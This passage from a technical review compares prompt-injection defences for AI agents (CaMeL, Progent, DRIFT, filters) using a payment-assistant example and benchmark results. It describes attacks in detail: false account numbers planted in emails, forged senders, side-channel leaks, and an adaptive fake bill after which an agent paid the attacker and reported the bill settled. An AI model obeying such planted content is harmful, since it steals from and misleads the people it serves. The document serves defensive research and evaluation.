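The plan still limits what the attacker can do. Foerster and colleagues rank the attacker's goals by how much each requires. One false answer is enough to send the agent to another website or make its task fail. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a transfer, an agent signed in to the bank, and at least two consistent false answers, for instance about the recipient field and the confirmation button.

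That ranking is less reassuring for the invoice assistant. Its plan always includes a transfer, and it pays through a tool without having to find a confirmation button, so an attacker can redirect a payment with one false account number.

An attacker may also be able to influence which branch a program takes. Suppose the assistant's program asks the quarantined model whether an email shows that a manager has approved an invoice, and pays if the answer is yes. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain an instruction, but an email that produces a false "yes" still gets the invoice paid. The program should look for the approval in the company's accounting system, where a supplier cannot enter one.

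### Leaks that data tags miss

In its normal mode, CaMeL tracks only explicit data flow, as FIDES does, so it can miss a secret that a program reveals through its choice of actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes these side channels as indirect signals, such as timing or errors, that reveal a system's internal state without breaking an explicit policy.

In this example, the user has asked the assistant to check a supplier's current prices if a rival has made an offer:

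```
if rival_offer_found:
    open_page(supplier_website)
```

The website's address is the same whatever the emails contain, so a check on the address alone would find nothing private and allow the visit. But a supplier who can recognise the assistant's visit learns that a rival has made an offer. One visit reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question, and ten such answers can identify one value among 1,024 (2^10).

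CaMeL's designers analysed several side channels in their own system, which *PolicySniff* (2026) summarises:

- **Conditional requests:** the program contacts an outside server only if a private value meets some condition, as in the example above.
- **Errors:** a private value causes an error, which changes the actions that an outsider can see afterwards.
- **Timing:** a program with access to a clock can learn something from how long an operation takes.

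Strict mode addresses the leaks through conditional requests and errors by tracking what each action depends on as well as what it contains. In the example, the visit would inherit the tags of the emails that determined whether it happened. A suitable policy would then refuse the visit, because the supplier is not allowed to read the rival's email. CaMeL avoids the leak in the timing example more simply, because its interpreter does not give code access to a clock.

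These leaks are harder to exploit than a false account number. An outsider cannot add the conditional visit to the program, so the user's own request has to produce it. The attacker must also observe the result and know what it means. If a company's secrets are worth that effort to an attacker, strict mode may be justified even though the agent will complete fewer tasks.

No interpreter can close every channel through which information can leak. *PolicySniff* describes an observer who runs programs on the same graphics processor as an agent's model, measures their performance, and uses the measurements to try to infer which policy the agent is working under. The observer needs access to that hardware, but the attack needs no visible tool call, so a check on tool calls cannot detect it.

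### When the harm is in the answer

Planted text can cause harm through a person, even if the agent takes no action. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF that tells the reader to forward it to an outside address. If the agent includes that instruction in its summary, the user may think it is genuine and send the file. Limiting the agent's permissions does not prevent this, because the user has permission to send files.

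Dziemian and colleagues observe that users tend to see only an agent's final response. A user who asks an agent who sent an email is unlikely to open the email and check. The forged senders in ChatGPT and Claude are therefore a security problem, even though both agents only answered a question. In the Slack example, the user might act on a sensitive message because it appeared to come from the administrator.

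Tallam and Miller propose scanning each answer for suspicious addresses, planted commands and contradictions before the user sees it. This might catch the line in the PDF. It would be less likely to catch a false account number, because it looks like a real one.

Data tags can also cover the assistant's answer, and Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to do this. Choosing the policy is difficult. A rule against untrusted text in answers would prevent an assistant from summarising email, since everything in an email comes from an outsider. Showing the source beside each important claim makes more sense. The assistant could write that, according to an email received on 3 December, the supplier has a new account. Ordinary software should fill in the sender and date from the mail service's record, so that a forged name in the body cannot replace them. The user would still have to judge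 whether to believe the email.

### Paying the right account

Labels alone cannot stop variant B of the invoice attack, because the supplier's real account number and the attacker's have the same label if both arrive by email. The company needs information from another source to tell them apart.

Three remedies deal with this in different ways:

| Remedy | What it does | Where it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
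| Verified supplier register | Replaces the email's account number with one the company has already checked | New suppliers, changed accounts, and false entries in the register | Someone has to maintain it |
| Confirmation through a second channel | Checks a new number with the supplier, for example by phone | The attacker controls that channel too, or supplied the phone number | Delay, and an employee's time |
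| Payment limit | Caps the loss if every other check fails | Any theft below the limit | Large genuine payments need separate approval |

The register is the strongest remedy for routine payments, but it is only as reliable as the procedure for changing it. The company can protect that procedure by confirming changes through a phone call to a number it already held. New suppliers are harder to verify because the company may have no earlier number. An employee could find a number through a source the supplier doesn't control, such as a public business registry, or ask a colleague who has dealt with the supplier in person.

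A payment limit does nothing to identify a false number, and its value depends on how it is set. If the company limits the assistant's total payments to L per day and discovers the fraud after d days, the most it can lose is:

maximum loss = L × d

If the limit is 10,000 a day and the real supplier complains after 30 days, the company could lose 300,000. A limit on each payment without a daily total would be worse, since the attacker could send any number of small invoices. For a supplier that normally bills 1,200 a month, a monthly limit of 2,000 would reduce the possible loss on that supplier to 2,000 over those 30 days.

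The remedies work best together, with the strictest checks on the riskiest actions. Tallam and Miller similarly propose light checks for reading a calendar and multi-factor approval for a bank transfer. The approver should also check the account number, because confirming the approver's identity does not show that the payment is going to the right account.

These are ordinary business controls, and human clerks need them for the same reason. A clerk who would never obey a hidden instruction can still pay the wrong account if the email is the only source for the account number. A better model might notice a suspicious detail, but it would still need another source to find the supplier's real account number.

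When untrusted content must supply a value, separating instructions from data solves only part of the problem. The designer also needs an independent source to check the value against, or a way to limit the harm if the value is wrong. Such a source exists for a supplier's bank account and often for the author of a software fix, whose identity the hosting site can confirm. An assistant that chooses a hotel from online reviews is much less likely to have one. No register lists the honest reviews, so the assistant can compare several sites and book a room that the traveller can cancel.

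## How architectural defences perform in independent tests

The headline figures for CaMeL, Progent and FIDES come from their own designers. Other researchers have since tested CaMeL and Progent and found that the protected agents often finish much less of their work than those figures suggest.

A test has to measure separately whether a defence stops fixed attacks, whether it stops an attacker who adapts, and whether the agent still does its job. A defence can score well on one measure and badly on another, as results from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) show.

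| Setup on AgentDyn | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that never runs | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with no defence | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini with no defence | 0.4% | 65.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score here means little, because an agent that never runs would get the same score. GPT-5 mini's score, which suggests near immunity without any defence, is also misleading. Li and colleagues suspect that newer models have seen this attack in training, and adaptive attacks on the same model usually succeeded in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

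### What AgentDojo leaves out

Most of the designers' figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that suits defences that fix a plan in advance. In 91 of its 97 user tasks, the agent can work out every step from the request. For example, paying the bill in a named file always means reading the file and sending money. Only the other six require planning that depends on what the agent finds, so a defence that forbids such planning loses little of its score.

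The tasks are also short, averaging 3.5 steps. Apart from the planted text, the emails and web pages contain few instructions, so a filter can score well by removing every instruction it finds. Real websites and emails contain many useful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying.

Xiang and colleagues object that the attacker's goal in AgentDojo stays the same whatever the user has asked for, so the harmful action often looks nothing like the legitimate one. A real attacker might instead change a payment from $100 to $1,000. In other respects, AgentDojo gives the attacker too much power. Li and colleagues point out that it puts the attacker's text in the main body of a harmless person's website, where a defence cannot tell it from the owner's words.

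### Longer tasks with useful instructions

Li and colleagues published AgentDyn in February 2026 to fill these gaps. They wrote 60 open-ended tasks in three groups: shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily chores such as email and bills. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its group produces 560 attack cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps and involves three applications, and the agent has about 33 tools to choose from. Planted text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertisement.

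Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way. In the simulated bank, for instance, a payment above $500 does not go through until the user verifies the account with a one-time password that the bank emails. An invoice assistant would have to find that email and give the bank the password, although the user's request mentioned neither step.

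The researchers tested ten defences. Four of these, CaMeL, Progent, tool filtering and DRIFT, limit what the agent can do. In tool filtering, a model selects the tools a task seems to need and removes the rest before the agent starts. In DRIFT, a model plans the tool calls and their arguments in advance, and a model later judges whether the agent may depart from that plan.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack, then the success rate of a fixed attack from AgentDojo.

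| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% and 37.8% | 51.7% and 20.6% | 71.7% and 0.9% |
| Tool filtering | 8.3% and 4.2% | 1.7% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% and 1.7% | 25.0% and 1.6% | 16.7% and 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% and 0.8% | 36.7% and 1.1% | 28.3% and 0.2% |

All four defences reduced successful attacks, but they also made agents complete far fewer tasks. GPT-4o completed 32 of the 60 tasks without a defence, 18 with DRIFT, 5 with tool filtering and 4 with Progent. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already resisted the fixed attack, DRIFT lowered the attack success rate by 0.7 percentage points and the task completion rate by 43 points.

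Tool filtering fails because tools that the agent needs later look unnecessary at the start. Progent can change its policy during a task, but Li and colleagues found that it struggled to set accurate permissions for a large set of tools, and that its errors built up over long tasks. For example, if a policy wrongly blocked one necessary call in ten, and any blocked call ruined the task, the agent would complete 69% (0.9^3.5) of tasks with 3.5 steps and 48% (0.9^7) of tasks with seven.

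DRIFT's results varied between models in ways that are hard to explain by its design alone. GPT-5.1 completed 37 tasks without a defence and 1 with DRIFT, so the model and DRIFT may not have worked together properly. But Alibaba's Qwen3 235B completed 22 tasks with DRIFT, up from 14 without it, perhaps because the advance plan helped a weaker model keep to the task.

Detectors did not solve the problem. With Protect AI's detector in place, no model completed more than one task. Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model, best balanced task completion with resistance to attacks, completing 55% of tasks and obeying 9% of attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that such training may be more practical than the other approaches. That conclusion is doubtful because it rests on tests with a fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta SecAlign with an adaptive one.

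### Whether missing policies explain CaMeL's zero

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models, weak or strong, so the models' abilities cannot be the main reason it failed. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to CaMeL's fixed program, because every AgentDyn task depends on an instruction that the agent finds only after the program is written.

Missing policies could also have caused the failures. CaMeL relies on policies written for particular tools, and its designers wrote policies for the tools in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues used the official code, but they do not mention writing policies for AgentDyn's new tools. Ma and colleagues later left CaMeL out of their own tests on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies.

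The effect of a missing policy depends on whether the software allows or refuses calls to a tool without one. *MetaPI* (2026) ran CaMeL with a default that allows every tool call. A missing policy can't block anything under that default, so the fixed program would have to be the cause of the zero. If the software instead refused every tool without a policy, CaMeL would fail most tasks however well it planned.

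*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL with security policies in place. The researchers wrote the policies for their own set of tools and marked which fields in each tool's results CaMeL could trust. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time and CaMeL completed 13.3% of ordinary tasks. The tasks differ from AgentDyn's, and some may have been too hard for the models even without CaMeL. Still, the result suggests that writing policies doesn't by itself make CaMeL useful.

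Li and colleagues also put CaMeL at a disadvantage by telling every agent to finish its task without asking the user for confirmation. They did this because agents kept stopping to ask about steps such as one-time passwords. But CaMeL relies on the user to settle cases that a policy refuses, so the instruction removed part of how it normally works.

The fixed program is probably the main reason CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, since it would prevent CaMeL from following the benchmark's instructions even with perfect policies. Running CaMeL on AgentDyn with every call allowed would settle the question, because completing no tasks even then would rule out the policies as the cause.

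A better planner might also score above zero. A one-time password is a common obstacle, and a developer could mention it in the planning model's standing instructions, as Foerster and colleagues did with cookie banners.

### When the attacker adapts

AutoDojo, from June 2026, adds an adaptive attacker to AgentDojo and AgentDyn. A language model starts from the success rates of known attacks, guesses what kind of defence is in place and writes a new attack in each of six rounds. The attacker then keeps the most successful new attack text, which has to work for many different user requests.

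Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models this way. Their main results cover 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. They left out the office workspace because agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of its cases.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-4o mini | Fixed attack, GPT-4o mini | Adaptive attack, GPT-4o mini | Adaptive attack, range over five models |
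|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 1.8% to 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% | 0.8% to 28.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 0.5% to 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 1.0% to 9.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 0.3% to 4.4% |

In one banking case, an adaptive attack got past PIGuard, the filter that had stopped every fixed attack. The user asked the agent to pay a December bill, and the attacker wanted a payment to their own account. The fixed attack was a message addressed to the AI, and PIGuard removed almost all of it. The adaptive attack looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

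Progent resisted attacks much better. Adaptive attacks did slightly worse than the fixed one on GPT-4o mini and slightly better on some other models, but never succeeded more than 7.7% of the time. Progent left GPT-4o mini almost as useful as before, but lowered task completion on the other models by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points.

These figures may understate the risk. Ma and colleagues required the final attack to be new text, whereas a real attacker would reuse a known attack if it worked better. To save money, they also developed the attacks against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper supporting model than the versions in the final test. An attacker who practised on the final versions might succeed more often.

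Six rounds is also a small budget. In tests of whether attackers could extract secrets from a model, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that evaluations with fewer than 50 to 100 rounds could greatly overestimate how well a defence works. Doubling AutoDojo's budget to 12 rounds raised attack success against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%, but that is weak evidence about Progent, which poses a different problem for the attacker.

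CaMeL was the most secure of the ten. All the attacks that got past it were in the travel environment, where some attackers only want the agent to recommend a particular hotel. CaMeL isn't meant to stop harm done through text alone, which may explain these failures.

With its designers' own policies switched on, CaMeL completed between 26% and 53% of ordinary tasks, 25 to 51 percentage points less than the same models without it. Its designers had reported a loss of about seven points. They used a different model and all four environments, so the results are not directly comparable, but developers cannot count on the smaller loss.

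On AgentDyn, Progent did worse in both respects. GPT-4o mini completed 6.7% of tasks with Progent and 46.7% without it. Adaptive attacks against the defended agent succeeded 12.7% of the time, and non-adaptive attacks 15.2%. Low task completion therefore does not guarantee that attacks will fail. With ROPE, the same model completed 43.3% of tasks, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. The ROPE paper reported 36.7% task completion for the same model and benchmark, so differences of a few points between tests may mean little.

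These tests are independent for CaMeL and Progent but not for every defence. The AgentDyn and AutoDojo teams overlap, and both include designers of DRIFT and PIGuard. Several members of the AutoDojo team also designed ROPE. PIGuard's poor results are more credible because its own designers helped report them, but ROPE's good results still need confirmation by a separate team.

### Results by type of request

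Ma and colleagues also compared three types of request. Fully specified requests state both the action and its values, such as changing an address to one the user gives. Param-open requests leave a value to outside content, and action-open requests leave the action itself to outside content.

The table shows adaptive attack success on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Fully specified | Value left open | Action left open |
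|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

Filters did worst when the user's request did not specify an action. Progent and DRIFT did not show this weakness. For many such requests, the initial policy or plan includes only read-only tools, so a payment falls outside it however the attacker words the injection. The actions the user wanted also fall outside it, unless the system later expands it.

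Progent and DRIFT were weakest when the user left a value open. The invoice assistant is in this position.

The results for action-open requests come from only four user tasks and 24 attack cases, so one more successful attack raises the success rate by about four percentage points. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks on Progent succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases, or 20.8%. The sample is too small to establish a weakness in Progent, but the result is a reason not to assume that its low rate on GPT-4o mini holds for other models.

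### The LaunchSafe re-test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe attacked the part of Progent that seems easiest to deceive, the language model that revises its policy. They disguised the attacker's action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, hoping the model would add the required permission.

The study used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. It combined the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal, and ran the full set three times.

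| Environment | Attack success: no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Progent, fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise it again. Progent's designers also found low rates in their own adaptive tests on GPT-4o.

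The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the command to fool the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey it, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one in Slack. A better attacker might find text that fools the policy model and still gets the agent to obey.

In the workspace environment, the agent ignored planted text even without a defence. In one case the researchers traced, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments, and the agent read a calendar entry containing a planted command but summarised the appointments without obeying it. Progent still halved the number of tasks the agent completed in this environment, although it had no successful attacks to prevent. Across all three environments, the protected agent also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

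Repeating the study three times shows the result is stable for these tasks, but not that it would hold for others. The study covers one small model, one template for the adaptive attack and 24 user tasks. It has not been peer-reviewed, and LaunchSafe sells security tools built on the same principle as Progent. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say the result doesn't prove such defences are more robust.

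The test they most want to see next is one in which the attacker uses only actions the agent already has permission to take, as with the false account number in variant B of the invoice attack.

### Other comparisons from late 2026

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL again had the lowest attack success rate but made the agent much less useful. On test cases that the researchers generated, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of tasks with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so CaMeL's lead over PromptArmor may amount to two attacks. PromptArmor's advantage in task completion is much too large to be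 chance.

Both designs did less well when *INFUSE* (2026) adapted them to a coding agent, which writes shell commands as free text instead of calling separate tools. The paper's version of Progent splits each command into parts and checks them against a list. Its simplified control based on CaMeL leaves out the interpreter and second model. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success, and the Progent version cut the agent's usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where it was measured. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations. The finding still matters to developers of coding agents, because a rule about a tool called "send_money" is much easier to write than a rule about every command that could have the same effect.

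AgentDyn, AutoDojo and the LaunchSafe study all omit FIDES, so they provide no independent check on the figures from its designers at Microsoft. The tests also give poor coverage of the newest and strongest models. Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which they describe as a frontier model, but only without a defence or with PIGuard. Stronger models may plan better under CaMeL and write better policies for Progent, but they may also resist attacks well enough that a defence with high overhead adds little.

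All these comparisons use invented mailboxes, banks and websites. They can show whether an attack works under known conditions, but not how often criminals would try it against a company's agent or how long staff would tolerate a system that blocks their work.

### What a proof covers and what needs testing

If its assumptions hold, CaMeL's control-flow guarantee rules out a class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. Testing can't establish that, however many attacks fail. In AutoDojo, for example, none of 389 adaptive attacks succeeded against CaMeL on GPT-4o mini. Even if those attacks were a random sample of all possible ones, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%.

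But the proof depends on assumptions about the software and the policies, and says nothing about how useful the agent will be. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence:

| Claim about the invoice assistant | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An email cannot add a new action to the plan | A proof based on the design |
| The software labels and checks every value correctly | Verification of the code, or tests that look for bugs |
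| The payment policy stops thefts and allows genuine bills | Tests with realistic bills and attackers who know the policy |
| Employees refuse the right requests | Studies of people using the system |
| The assistant finishes enough work to be worth having | Measurements on the company's own tasks |

A software bug can break a guarantee even when the design is sound. Choi and colleagues attacked CaMeL's software and found that it lost "untrusted" tags, a bug that a proof about an ideal interpreter would not have revealed.

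A policy can also be flawed even when the software enforces it perfectly. Xiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet of flowers. The agent looks up the price on the web, where planted text gives a much larger amount. CaMeL's payment policy for AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user, but it does not require a trusted source for the amount. The user named Joe, so CaMeL makes the inflated payment while still enforcing the policy as guaranteed. AgentDojo's tasks are unlikely to reveal such a gap, because the policy only had to work for those tasks.

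Narisetty and colleagues propose a tougher standard for future tests. The attacker would know the exact policy and could forge the source of a value, exploit side channels, or try to persuade the user to approve an exception. Testers would measure attack success, completed tasks, and how often the system asks the user for approval. The approval count matters because a system can look secure and useful when a simulated user always answers correctly, but real employees often will not.
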